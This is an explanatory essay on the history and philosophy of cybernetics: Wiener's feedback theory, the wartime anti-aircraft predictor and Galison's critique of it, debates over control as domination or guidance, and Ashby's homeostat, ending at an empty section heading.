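# Control and domination in cybernetics: what it means to steer a machine

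## What cybernetics meant by control and steering

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. It took shape in the 1940s among mathematicians, engineers and physiologists. Its central idea is feedback, in which the result of a system's action returns to the system and its next action depends on that result. A thermostat and a person reaching for a cup both work this way, and the field's founders held that the same analysis covers both.

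The cyberneticians used "control" in a narrower and more technical sense than the everyday one, and much of the disagreement about the idea depends on what they meant by it. In everyday speech, control means that one party gives orders and another obeys, so many readers have distrusted a general science of control because it can look like a general science of domination. Others read the same literature and found nearly the opposite, a practical way of getting along with things that nobody fully understands.

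### The word and the movement

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener recounts in *Cybernetics* (1948) that he and his colleagues had no common name for their subject until the summer of 1947, when they formed one from the Greek *kubernetes*, steersman. They chose it to honour ships' steering engines, which were among the earliest well-developed feedback mechanisms, and an 1868 paper on governors by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Governors hold a steam engine to a steady speed, and the word "governor" comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin.

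When Wiener chose the word "cybernetics", he did not know it had a political past. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his 1950 book for general readers, he reported learning later that the French physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used the term for political science. Peter Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* traces the Greek adjective further back, to Plato, who wrote of a science of piloting. Critics who associate "cybernetics" with government therefore have a historical basis for doing so, although the word's origin is very limited evidence about the science itself.

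The ideas came partly from Wiener's wartime work with the engineer Julian Bigelow on aiming anti-aircraft guns. In 1943 the two men and the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published a short paper, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the sociologist and historian Andrew Pickering writes that engineers had long known devices that reduce the gap between a present state and an intended one. The paper's main step, in his account, was to treat purpose in general as the closing of such a gap, in machines, animals and people alike.

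From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy Foundation in New York sponsored ten conferences on cybernetics. According to Wiener, the organisers limited each one to about twenty people, who spent two days presenting informal papers, arguing and eating together. Psychologists and anthropologists joined the mathematicians and physiologists. Two of the anthropologists, Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, urged Wiener to work on the problems of society. Wiener, the founder of the field, was more doubtful than some of his admirers about steering a society, and he declined. He argued that useful social statistics need long runs of data under roughly constant conditions, and that a major invention changes those conditions in an economy.

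A British group, the Ratio Club, began to meet in 1949. Its members included the mathematician Alan Turing, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who later stated a law about how many responses a regulator needs. Asaro notes that the club cared more about building working machines than the Macy circle did. Walter's "tortoises" of 1948–49, for example, were small robots that wandered until their batteries ran low and then headed for a light above a hutch, where they recharged. Jonathan Goodwin's *Is the Network a Brain?*, a review of Pickering's history of the British work, calls this tradition less militarist. The difference was one of degree, since the club's founder, the physiologist John Bates, had also spent the war working on gun targeting.

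Cybernetics did not last as a discipline. Pickering, interviewed for Cosmonaut's *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain* (2021), says that the meetings had held together brain science, feedback engineering, information theory and computing, which later separated again. Asaro dates this slow dissolution to the 1970s. The discipline faded just as its practical impact took hold, according to an interview with the philosopher Anna-Verena Nosthoff from the Institute of Network Cultures (2026). Critics in the post-war decades could argue with books, journals and conferences, but once computers had become personal, they could only criticize its effects.

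### A feedback loop and how it fails

A feedback loop has four parts: a goal, a sensor, a comparison and an action. In a thermostat, the goal is the temperature set on the dial. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, the device compares the two, and if the room is too cold, it opens the damper or sends more fuel to the furnace. The warmer room then changes the next reading. Engineers call this negative feedback because the action opposes the departure from the goal. One object can serve as more than one part. In James Watt's governor, two weighted arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and rods connect them to the steam valve. The arms' movement both registers the speed and closes the valve.

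Wiener defined feedback as control based on actual rather than expected performance. In his example, a lift's outer door must open only when the lift is there, because a lift sent to that floor may have been delayed and a passenger could step into the shaft. He contrasted machines that use feedback with the dancing figures on a music box, which follow a fixed pattern and take in nothing from outside.

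Control in the cybernetic sense means keeping a system near a goal by sensing and correcting. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996), points out that animals also have control without feedback. He adds that control in animals, machines and societies works through different mechanisms, which have little in common beyond very general notions such as feedback. In 2021 he thought this a little harsh, because he no longer believed that everyone who needed the idea of a working feedback channel had already absorbed it.

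To see what a loop can do and how it can go wrong, suppose a ship points 8 degrees to the right of its course, and the helmsman reads the compass and makes one correction at every step. Errors to the right are positive, and errors to the left are negative.

| Size of each correction | Compass reading used | Error, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Half the error | Current | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| The whole error | Current | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
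| 2.5 times the error | Current | 8, −12, 18, −27 |
| Half the error | One step old | 8, 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0 |
| The whole error | One step old | 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 |

If the reading is up to date, correcting by half the error returns the ship to its course gradually, and correcting by the whole error returns it in one step. Correcting by 2.5 times the error makes the ship overshoot its course by more than the original error, and each further correction makes the error larger. If each correction is *k* times the error, the next error is (1 − *k*) times the present one, so the error shrinks as long as *k* is between 0 and 2.

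The last row of the table uses a correction that was perfect when the reading was fresh, but the reading is now one step old. At the third step the ship is exactly on course, but the helmsman is still responding to the earlier error of 8 and steers 8 degrees to the left. The swing never dies out. With the delay, next error = present error − *k* × previous error, and the error shrinks only if *k* lies between 0 and 1. The one-step delay has halved the limit on how strong the correction can be before the error stops shrinking. At half strength the ship still overshoots, but it eventually settles on course.

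Steering can also fail because the corrections are too weak. If a side wind pushes the ship 1 degree further to the right at every step, a helmsman with current readings who removes half the error each time will end up 2 degrees off course, where correction and wind balance. One who removes only a tenth of it will drift out to 10 degrees and stay there. Stronger corrections fix this problem but ruin a loop with a delay in it, so a steersman who does not know which problem he has may choose the wrong remedy.

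Wiener treated the same problem for continuous signals. For a loop whose only complication is a fixed delay, he derived a limit of 1 on the strength of the feedback, meaning that the signal must come back round the loop weaker than it went in. His best example is the automatic steering of a ship by gyrocompass. Suppose the rudder turns at a speed set by how far the compass shows the ship to be off course. The rudder keeps turning for as long as the ship is off course, so by the time the ship points the right way, the rudder is far over and carries the ship past its heading. In Wiener's analysis, no amount of feedback from the compass alone can steady the ship. The usual cure was a second loop that fed back the rudder's angle, so that this angle, rather than the rudder's speed of turning, followed the error in the ship's course.

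The founders took failures of this kind as evidence that people and machines work on the same principle. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes patients overshoot when they reach for something and then swing uncontrollably. He immediately named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. Patients who lose the sense of where their limbs are have the opposite trouble. Their muscles may be sound, but they get no feedback about how far the hand still has to go, so they cannot pick up a pencil without looking.

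Wiener and Rosenblueth then tried to predict how fast a muscle would tremble. They fixed a cat's thigh muscle to a lever and loaded it until a tap would set off a regular trembling. Using measurements of single nerve pulses and the methods that engineers applied to unstable machines, they calculated a rate of about 13.9 oscillations a second. The muscle trembled at rates between 7 and 30, mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, though he also thought the work too hurried to publish without further experiments. The result supports the claim that engineers' mathematics can describe a reflex. It gives much less support for applying that mathematics to a factory or a government, where Shalizi's objection has most force.

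### Mastery or guidance

Defenders of cybernetics can point to negative feedback as an obvious reply to the charge of domination. If domination means imposing one's ends on a person, a machine or nature without having to heed the response, then a system that depends on the response does not seem to dominate. Steering means guiding, by repeated correction, something that also moves under forces the steerer does not control, as a helmsman guides a ship in the wind.

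Wiener wrote that controlling another person's actions means sending them a message in the imperative mood. For the control to work, he said, the sender must take notice of return messages showing that the person has understood the order and obeyed it. This definition fits a prison guard's orders, because it doesn't require the sender to hear that an order was a bad one. In the same passage, Wiener held that giving an order to a machine is not essentially different from giving one to a person. He meant this as a point about the theory of messages, but it understandably alarmed people who did not want to be put on the same footing as machines.

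Cybernetics can be read in two ways. On the first reading, it is a science of mastery that uses feedback to make machines, people and nature serve ends fixed in advance. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger is its best-known critic in these terms, and according to the publisher's summary of Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), people often think of the field as a grim military or industrial science of control. On the second reading, cybernetics is a practice of guiding what no one can fully know. Bateson understood it this way, as did the British management theorist Stafford Beer, at least as Pickering (2010) interprets him.

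Wiener's writing supports reading control as both command and guidance. He wrote of the commands through which people exercise control over their environment, and in a nearby passage he described information as what people exchange with the outer world while they adjust to it. The clearest case of guidance in *Cybernetics* is his account of driving on an icy road. A driver who waits for the car's ordinary behaviour to show how slippery the road is will find out by skidding. Drivers therefore give the wheel a series of small, quick turns, too slight to throw the car off but large enough to feel how it grips, and adjust their steering accordingly. The driver does not master the ice but still decides where the car is going.

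### Four claims in one word

Critics and defenders of cybernetics often have different relationships in mind when they argue about whether it involves domination. There are at least four such relationships, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to another.

One complaint is that science treats rivers, animals and soils as things for people to dominate. Pickering, in *The Cybernetic Brain*, instead presents the history of cybernetics as an alternative to the modern urge to dominate nature and one another. Even if he is right, governments and firms may not have used the same techniques gently.

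Wiener was troubled most by a separate matter, the domination of people by rulers who use machines. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, dated 1947, he wrote that he and his colleagues were contributing to the concentration of power, which he thought always ended up in the hands of the most unscrupulous people. Some people hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh this, but he called that hope very slight. He had already warned American trade union officials about automatic factories. They listened sympathetically, but he got no further.

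In the nineteenth century, the novelist Samuel Butler imagined machines dominating people. Wiener thought that automatic control had turned Butler's metaphor into an immediate and literal problem, but his argument was mostly about wages. He wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the next would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. An average worker might then have nothing left to sell. Machines could do this without having any goals of their own, so the claim that machines harm people needs less evidence than the claim that they rule them.

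The last case is the domination of machines by people. Wiener called automatic machines mechanical slaves and saw no cruelty in owning them. He worried about competition, because anyone who has to compete with slave labour must accept the conditions of slave labour. Complete command over machines could therefore deepen the subjection of the people who work beside them. Whether such command could wrong the machines themselves is a further question, which did not arise for a steam governor.

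### Four questions to ask of a loop

The same feedback mechanism can serve very different relationships, so its presence does not show whether anyone dominates anyone else. To judge that, it is more useful to ask who sets the goal, what the system senses, who can correct whom, and whether the person or thing under control can change the goal. These questions apply whether the system is a gun, a national economy or a piece of software.

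A household thermostat is an easy case. The householder sets the goal, and the device senses the temperature at one spot on one wall. It does not detect the damp in the back bedroom or the price of oil. It corrects the room's temperature, and the householder can change its setting by turning the dial. Nobody objects that the room cannot change the goal.

Equipment can also limit the person who operates it. Wiener described a railway signalman who sets points and signals with levers. Because snow may bend a signal arm or frost may jam the points, each sends its actual position back to the tower, and the signalman must act on that position rather than the one he ordered. He controls the equipment, but the levers also interlock so that he cannot choose some of the more disastrous combinations. Engineers outside the tower intended this limit, and most passengers would welcome it.

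Now suppose the householder is a landlord who moves the thermostat's dial into a locked office and sets it at 14 degrees for a building full of tenants. The loop has the same sensor, comparison and rule for burning fuel as before, and it will hold the building at 14 degrees very reliably. The tenants can complain, withhold the rent or bring in their own heaters. Only the heaters affect the thermometer reading, and the thermostat responds to the extra heat by turning the furnace down.

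## The anti-aircraft predictor: control modelled on an enemy

During the Second World War, Wiener tried to predict a bomber's position from a few seconds of its track, accurately enough for anti-aircraft gunners to aim at it. The gunners could not communicate with the crew and knew little about them except where their aircraft had just been. Wiener's machine never went into service, but the work led him and two colleagues to define purpose in a way that applies to both people and torpedoes. The historian Peter Galison later argued that this view of people is still shaped by how Wiener had modelled the enemy pilot.

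### Aiming ahead of the aircraft

*The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) recounts that Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, on 20 September 1940, while German bombers were attacking Britain. A shell could take 20 seconds or more to reach a high-flying bomber, so a gunner who aimed at the bomber's current position would miss. That December the National Defense Research Committee, which Bush had founded, gave Wiener a contract to work on prediction. According to *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, Mindell's (1996) history of control engineering, Wiener then hired Bigelow, who had worked for Sperry Gyroscope and IBM.

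The aiming devices of the time assumed that the aircraft would fly straight. They multiplied its speed by the shell's time of flight and added the result to its present position. In his final report to the committee, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) explained why this often failed. No pilot can hold a straight course through moving air, and the crew tracking the aircraft also make errors. An error too small to spoil a shot at the aircraft's present position can cause a miss when the device projects it 20 seconds ahead.

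Wiener first looked for an electrical circuit that would shift the whole signal forward in time. He tried the idea on Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer, with tracks of straight segments. The forecasts were good along the straight parts but overshot enormously at every corner. When he added more stages to the circuit to make it more accurate, the overshoot grew exponentially. He concluded that a predictor has to give up some accuracy to remain stable, and that he needed a numerical measure to find the best compromise.

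The obvious measure was the number of hits, but he could not handle it mathematically, so he used the mean squared error, the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over time. He knew it was a poor substitute. Squaring gives the largest errors the most weight, although a shell that bursts more than 100 yards from an aircraft is, he wrote, as thoroughly wasted as one that bursts a mile away. A predictor also scores better for cutting an error from 20 yards to 15, although he assumed that a burst at either distance would destroy the aircraft.

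### How the method worked

Wiener and Bigelow started from a record of the aircraft's position at each second and calculated how far it had moved from one second to the next. They then measured how closely the movement in one second was related to the movement one second later, two seconds later and so on. This measure, the autocorrelation, is the average over the whole record of the product of two movements a fixed number of seconds apart.

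They also had to separate the aircraft's motion from the tracking crew's errors. The record showed little variation at periods of about 13.5 seconds, so they treated slower swings as the aircraft's motion and faster ones as tracking error.

To forecast the position 20 seconds ahead, they took the present position and added a weighted sum of the last ten one-second movements:

predicted position = present position + *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*m*₁₀

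Here *m*₁ is the latest movement, *m*₂ the one before it, and so on. The weights, *w*₁ to *w*₁₀, stay the same throughout the flight. Wiener chose the weights that minimize the mean squared error by solving ten linear equations built from the autocorrelations. The calculation does not require knowing why the aircraft moved as it did.

The rival to Wiener's method was the "memory-point" method of Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which extends a straight line from a remembered past position through the present one. It amounts to Wiener's formula with weights that come from a different source. If the remembered position is 10 seconds old and the forecast is for 20 seconds ahead, every weight is 2, because an aircraft on a steady course covers twice as much ground in the next 20 seconds as in the last 10.

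A made-up example shows how statistics change the forecast. Suppose that an aircraft's sideways drift averages zero over a long flight, and that on average 90% of any drift carries over from one second to the next. The aircraft is now drifting to the right at 1 yard a second. A straight-line rule predicts that it will be 20 yards further to the right in 20 seconds. The rule with the smallest mean squared error predicts only about 8 yards, because the drift will probably fade. Even this forecast, the best possible from the track, leaves about 72% of the variance in the aircraft's sideways movement unexplained, compared with 23% for a forecast 2 seconds ahead.

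### A useless miracle

The laboratory tests were encouraging. Bigelow built an apparatus in which a spot of light moved across a wall and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. The operator's control had a misleading feel and set the second spot's speed rather than its position. Bigelow deliberately made the task too hard so that the operator's track would waver somewhat like an aircraft's. He and Wiener used the autocorrelations of earlier runs to set the prediction circuit.

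At a demonstration of the predictor in July 1942, George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories felt as though it were reading his mind, Mindell reports. Warren Weaver, who ran the committee's work on aiming guns, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle". The difficulty was how far ahead it could predict. In *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview that shares its title with Galison's article, Galison says that Wiener never got it to work more than a couple of seconds in advance, and that even 10 seconds was too far.

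Weaver's section then asked for evidence from real aircraft. The Army's Anti-Aircraft Artillery Board gave Wiener records of two flights at Camp Davis, North Carolina, courses 303 and 304. Wiener counted a forecast as a hit if it fell within 40 yards of the aircraft's true position.

| Flight | Hits, statistical method | Hits, memory-point method | Closer forecast more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course 303 | 43 | 41 | Statistical, 67% of the time |
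| Course 304 | 48 | 53 | Memory-point, 57% of the time |

The result on course 303 makes the statistical method look better than it was, because Wiener had calculated its weights from that same flight. On course 304 he used the weights from 303, which is much closer to what a gun crew would need, and the simpler method scored more hits. Wiener suspected that a few very bad forecasts early in course 303 had distorted the weights, since squaring magnifies large errors.

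In January 1943 he reported another attempt, which started from Bode's forecast, corrected its sideways error statistically, and used data from both flights. The corrected method scored 23 hits on course 303 and 49 on course 304, against 22 and 55 for the plain ten-second memory point. He did not explain why both methods now scored so much lower on course 303. He wrote that it was easy to find statistical methods that did slightly better on either flight, but not on both.

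Two flights are a very small sample, and Wiener said that a proper design would need tens or even hundreds. But he was convinced that the main problem was the length of the forecast, because a pilot has a considerable chance of changing course within 20 seconds, whether he means to or not. Wiener expected his method to do better with shorter forecasts, but at short range it had to compete with light automatic guns firing tracer, which let the crew see where their shots were going and so reduced the need for an elaborate forecast. He advised the armed services to concentrate on predictors that were quick to produce and simple to use.

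The committee ended the project that month. Bigelow had told Weaver in November that the method had no practical application to aiming guns at that time, and he seriously doubted that Wiener would admit it. Wiener did so in his report three weeks later. Mindell still finds the decision a little odd, because Wiener's two contracts had cost only about $30,000, less than a third of one percent of the committee's spending in this field. He wonders whether Wiener fitted badly into the committee's culture, but admits that the surviving documents do not confirm it.

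### Pilot and gunner

Galison explains (in Najafi and Galison) that Wiener had no reason to separate the pilot from the aircraft. If an aircraft rocks from side to side every two seconds, the forecast is the same whether the cause is its design, the pilot's handling or gusts of wind. Wiener could treat pilot and aircraft together as a black box, a term that wartime radar engineers used for a circuit they knew by its performance rather than its wiring.

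The same calculation could include the gunner. He takes time to decide and to move his controls, and the gun takes time to turn. Wiener described both the pilot and the gunner as servomechanisms, machines that use feedback to pursue a goal. According to Galison, Wiener first described the enemy pilot from the outside because he had no other choice, then described his own side's gunner in the same way, even though he could have asked the gunner what he was thinking.

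Mindell's evidence complicates this order of events. In May 1941 the engineer Harold Hazen visited the Army's anti-aircraft research facilities and wrote to Weaver that they ought to study the human being as a servomechanism. Wiener first mentioned the human operator as a feedback element about a year later. In May 1942 E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories described a gun's tracking system in which an operator's eye and brain detect an error, his muscles amplify it, and a handwheel turns the sight to reduce it. Hazen and Ferrell were thinking about their own side's crews, so although the idea of a person as a feedback device came out of the war, they reached it without modelling an enemy pilot.

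Research on one's own side could be harsh. Psychologists working for the committee measured how drugs, electric shocks and loud noises affected an operator's performance. In one study they examined five British seamen who operated aiming equipment, two of whom had broken down in combat off Crete. The researchers did not know which two, and tried unsuccessfully to identify them with psychiatric interviews, inkblots, eye examinations and shocks. They wanted to know whether a man would remain a reliable part of the system under fire, and nothing in Mindell's account suggests that they asked the seamen what the system ought to do for them.

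### Purpose seen from outside

The general theory appeared in the month the predictor project ended. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying any object by its inputs and outputs, without considering its internal structure. Margaret Mead later called the paper "the first great paper on cybernetics", according to Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*.

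"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" sorts behaviour by a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, so a jumping cat is active and a thrown stone is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

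Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback during the action. A target-seeking torpedo corrects its course as it runs, whereas a snake strikes at a frog too fast for any correction. Feedback behaviour may also involve prediction. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. An anti-aircraft gunner likewise has to predict the paths of the aircraft and the shell.

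Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purpose was vague, and even "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because people choose a purpose when they act voluntarily. Someone who decides to drink from a glass does not order particular muscles to contract in a particular sequence. This is a good reason, but it relies on introspection, which fits poorly with a method limited to inputs and outputs. Rosenblueth and colleagues also claimed less about machines than their paper's reputation suggests. They applied a common analysis only to the behaviour of machines and organisms, and held that studying their structure reveals deep differences between them.

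In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition ruled out almost nothing. Galison gives Taylor's examples in Najafi and Galison. In one, a clock runs for many years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, so its final condition has a definite correlation in time with another event. In others, a brick falls off a building and kills a passer-by, and a lead weight on the rim of a roulette wheel makes some results more likely. The 1943 paper had named clocks and roulette wheels as things without purposes of their own, so two of Taylor's cases were versions of the paper's counterexamples.

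The feedback requirement rules out the clock and the brick. If the passer-by had stepped aside, the brick would have landed on the pavement, whereas the torpedo would have turned to follow its target if the target had moved. The loaded wheel is harder to rule out, because if the weight pulls it back to the same place whenever someone disturbs it, an observer who sees only the movement could take it for a correction.

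In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted that the loaded wheel was purposeful, as Galison recounts. They added that it was passive, unlike a guided missile. This conflicted with the 1943 paper, which had allowed only active behaviour to be purposeful. They also held that, as objects of scientific enquiry, human beings do not differ from machines.

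Taylor answered with an account of purpose that depended on desire and belief. Wiener's side has the better argument about prediction, because desire and belief add nothing to a prediction of where a torpedo will go. But they matter a great deal to whether anyone is dominating anyone else. A gunner can track an aircraft accurately while wanting to go home, and a purely external description of his tracking will not show that wish. Both he and the torpedo are purposeful under the 1943 definition, but only the gunner can serve someone else's purpose against his own wishes.

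### The enemy who thinks like oneself

Galison tries to explain how this external way of describing people spread. He distinguishes three Allied pictures of the enemy. Many Americans and Britons saw the Japanese as subhuman. Bomber crews saw almost nothing of the people in the cities far below them. Wiener's enemy was a cold, calculating opponent who was much like the engineer and whose actions the engineer could model. Galison argues in Najafi and Galison that this third picture was in many ways the most powerful and lasting, because the people who had drawn it could so easily apply it to themselves.

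Galison finds the same pattern in the history of bombing. During the war, experts from American industry advised on which parts of German industry to destroy. After the atomic bombings, American evaluators surveyed the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and began to ask what such a bomb would do to Pittsburgh. Planners then learned to map their own cities as targets. Galison says Wiener similarly extended the black box from the enemy pilot to the gunner and then to the human mind. By late 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring was compiling a list of mental abilities, initially fourteen, for Wiener to reproduce with circuits.

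Wiener later distinguished two kinds of opponent in a passage from *The Human Use of Human Beings* that Ekbia quotes at length in *Killing in the Name of Precision*. The Manichaean devil, named after an ancient religion that held evil to be an independent power, is determined to win. It bluffs, and if it sees someone beginning to discover its policy, it changes the policy. The Augustinian devil, named after the Christian theologian, has no power of its own and is only the measure of our weakness. It may be very hard to uncover, but it does not change its ways to confuse people once they have uncovered it. Wiener considered nature an opponent of the Augustinian kind.

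A bomber pilot under fire ought to be a Manichaean devil, an opponent who changes tactics to avoid defeat. Wiener's method could only work against an Augustinian devil, which does not adapt, because autocorrelations from past flights are useful only if future flights resemble them. In its preface to Wiener's report, the committee pointed out that if gunners became deadly enough against straight flight, enemy pilots would stop flying straight. Wiener dismissed deliberate evasion at 10,000 feet or more in his closing letter as too sharply curved to be worth predicting, which left pilots who were trying to fly straight through bumpy air.

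Wiener built the predictor because of an enemy, but very little in its mathematics was specific to an enemy, and the data did not come from one either. Courses 303 and 304 were flights at an American base, and the "pilot" in Bigelow's laboratory was an operator chasing a spot of light. Galison describes the predictor as starting afresh with each pilot and learning that man's habits, but in the tests Wiener reported, the weights came from whole flights recorded beforehand. Wiener called calculating the autocorrelations the difficult and expensive part of the work.

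This weakens the claim that cybernetics took a scheming opponent as its model of a person. Galison has a stronger case that the method treated the pilot as a source of regularities and did not account for anything he might do in response to the prediction. That omission is tolerable in a study of turbulence but serious in a general account of people, who often change their behaviour when they learn what someone expects of them.

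### Whether an origin in war fixes a meaning

Galison argues, in a passage quoted by a reader on the annotation service Hypothesis, that understanding the cultural meaning of cybernetic devices necessarily means tracing them back to the wartime vision of the pilot as a servomechanism. This is convincing if it means that the war explains how the ideas spread. As Galison notes in Najafi and Galison, thousands of engineers and scientists came out of the war with experience of black boxes and feedback, so many people were ready for Wiener's ideas. It is much harder to defend the stronger reading, that anyone who uses the ideas also takes on their military purpose.

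Galison himself does not go that far. He says that the Nazis developed life jackets in concentration camps, but that someone who puts one on is not invoking the Nazi system of extermination. He also rejects the opposite view, that people can borrow the language of command and control as though it had never been part of military organization. Ekbia, who traces drone warfare back to cybernetics, similarly denies that cybernetics led directly to it, and notes that the modern idea of control is older than both.

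Wiener's conduct is one reply to the charge that cybernetics has a military inheritance. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published "A Scientist Rebels", his refusal to help a guided-missile researcher who had asked for his wartime paper on prediction. Wiener founded cybernetics, and he evidently did not think that it committed him to making weapons. But the request shows that missile engineers expected his mathematics to be useful.

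Wiener's record was also less clean than the letter suggests. Mindell reports that during the war Wiener proposed shells filled with flammable gas to burn aircraft in flight, as well as ways of fire-bombing forests and grain. Mindell finds none of the later criticism of the military in Wiener's wartime writings, and says that Wiener did occasional military consulting until the early 1950s. His refusal is good evidence that his opinions changed, but much weaker evidence about the theory, which other people could use as they liked.

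Gregory Bateson's work is a better test because, as Galison remarks, he was not trying to kill people with torpedoes. He used the same idea, feedback, to understand societies and to redescribe the double bind, in which a person cannot satisfy one demand without violating another. Finding a double bind requires attending to how the demands look to the person caught in them, which Wiener could not do with a pilot.

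In her 1985 essay *Cyborg manifesto*, the feminist theorist Donna Haraway accepted the military ancestry but argued that it need not decide the future. She used the term "informatics of domination" for the new networks of power that were replacing older hierarchies and that treated machines, bodies and workers as information to code and rearrange. She included modern war among them, and noted that command, control, communication and intelligence was an $84 billion item in the 1984 American defence budget. But she also treated the cyborg, a hybrid of machine and organism, as a resource for the imagination. She wrote that cyborgs were the illegitimate offspring of militarism and capitalism, and that such offspring are often unfaithful to their origins. She hoped that they might even subvert "the manic compulsion to name the Enemy".

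Galison understands that Haraway wanted cybernetics because it let her describe the world without a romantic picture in which women belong to nature and men to technology, and he doesn't want to bring that picture back. But he warns that people who adopt cybernetics because it blurs human and machine also take on much else that belongs to it. The predictor suggests checking whether a system has any channel for the wishes of the person it is meant to control. Wiener had no reason to provide one, because a gunner has no use for the pilot's opinion of where the aircraft ought to go. A doctor or manager who borrows the same methods does have a reason to hear from the patient or employee, and will have to build that channel separately.

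## The homeostat: regulating what one does not understand

Wiener's predictor depended on records of past flights. In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby demonstrated a machine that could steady itself without records, forecasts or any description of what was disturbing it. He called it the homeostat, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as blood temperature nearly constant.

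The *Daily Herald* put the machine on its front page that December under the headline "The Clicking Brain Is Cleverer Than Man's", as Pickering recounts. Time's *The Thinking Machine* was more restrained, describing a modest black contraption in a mental hospital near Gloucester that looked like four storage batteries set in a square. The article reported that Ashby thought the machine was the closest thing yet to a synthetic human brain. In Pickering's *Sketches of Another Future* (2010), a talk based on his history of British cybernetics, the machine is the main evidence that cybernetics was about getting along with the unknown. Ashby's later results about regulation are harder to fit into that view.

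### Four needles in water

Each of the four units has a magnet on a pivot, which swings like a compass needle. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with a voltage across it. As the magnet turns, the wire picks up a different voltage, and the unit sends out a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position. The current flows to the other three units, where it passes through coils that pull on their magnets. Each magnet's movement therefore affects the other three, and their movements affect it in turn.

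Each connection has one adjustment that reverses the current and another that sets how much of it gets through. With some combinations of settings, all four needles come to rest at the centre and return there when someone pushes one aside. With others, they swing outwards faster and faster.

So far this is an ordinary feedback system, which an operator would have to adjust by hand. Ashby automated the adjustment with a stepping switch in each unit. The switch has 25 positions, and each one connects components with different values, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. When a needle swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the switch moves to the next position every two or three seconds until the needle comes back. The four switches together have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

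Chance comes in only when the builder chooses the values. After that, anyone who knew the positions of the four needles and the four switches could in principle calculate what would happen next. Someone who could see only the needles would sometimes see the machine change its behaviour for no apparent reason. Ashby thought this could settle an old dispute about whether living things are strictly determined or can change spontaneously. He argued that both sides were right, because the whole system is determined but the part people can observe can change spontaneously.

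### From disturbance to rest

In one run Ashby connected only two units. He controlled the effect of needle 1 on needle 2 by hand, and a switch controlled the effect of needle 2 on needle 1. At first, when needle 2 moved, needle 1 moved the same way, and this pushed needle 2 back. The feedback was negative, and both needles stayed near the centre.

Ashby then reversed the connection he controlled. Needle 1 now pushed needle 2 further in the direction it was already going, and needle 2 did the same to needle 1. Both swung past their limits. The switch moved one position, and the new setting happened to reverse the effect of needle 2 on needle 1. The two reversals cancelled out, the needles returned to the centre and the switch stopped. When Ashby reversed his connection a second time, the switch had to move three times before the needles settled.

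The machine had no means of identifying the fault. Its relay responds only to the size of the swing, so the switch would have moved in the same way for a broken wire or a finger on the needle. Ashby tested this with a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. He joined two needles with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached a combination that was stable with the fibre in place. When he gently removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new settings depended on it.

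### Ultrastability

Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable, meaning that it changes its own settings until its vital quantities return within limits. It has one feedback loop inside another. The inner loop corrects small movements of the needles, as a thermostat corrects small changes in temperature. The outer loop changes how the inner loop works, but only when a needle passes its limit.

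His best illustration is an automatic pilot. If the aeroplane rolls to the right, the device moves the ailerons, the flaps on the wings, to roll it back to the left. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary automatic pilot will make every roll worse and never correct the mistake. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed a limit, its settings would change until one of them levelled the aeroplane, provided there was enough height for the unsuccessful attempts.

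The designer of an ultrastable system needs less knowledge. Ashby wrote that to stabilise an ordinary system with a thousand variables, someone must get at least a thousand quantities right. An ultrastable system needs only about six general rules, specifying, for example, which quantities are vital and what their limits are. He thought this might explain how a limited number of genes can produce an animal that adapts to so much.

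Ashby found a natural case in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the biologist Herbert Jennings had studied. When Jennings sent a cloud of carmine grains at it, the animal first bent aside, then briefly reversed the current of water at its mouth, then shrank into its tube. If the grains kept coming, it eventually broke loose and swam away. Like the homeostat, it kept changing what it did until the trouble stopped. But it usually tried mild reactions before drastic ones, whereas his definition of trial and error requires that each trial be no better chosen than the last.

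Ashby went further and argued that living organisms must be ultrastable. He reasoned that if a frog's heart responds to a drug in one regular way all day and in another regular way the next morning, something in it must have been constant during each period and changed in between. This is good reasoning, but it does not show that the change came from random trials. Ashby admitted that direct evidence of such sudden, lasting changes inside nervous systems was almost entirely lacking, though he thought no one had looked for them systematically.

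### Acting without a picture of the world

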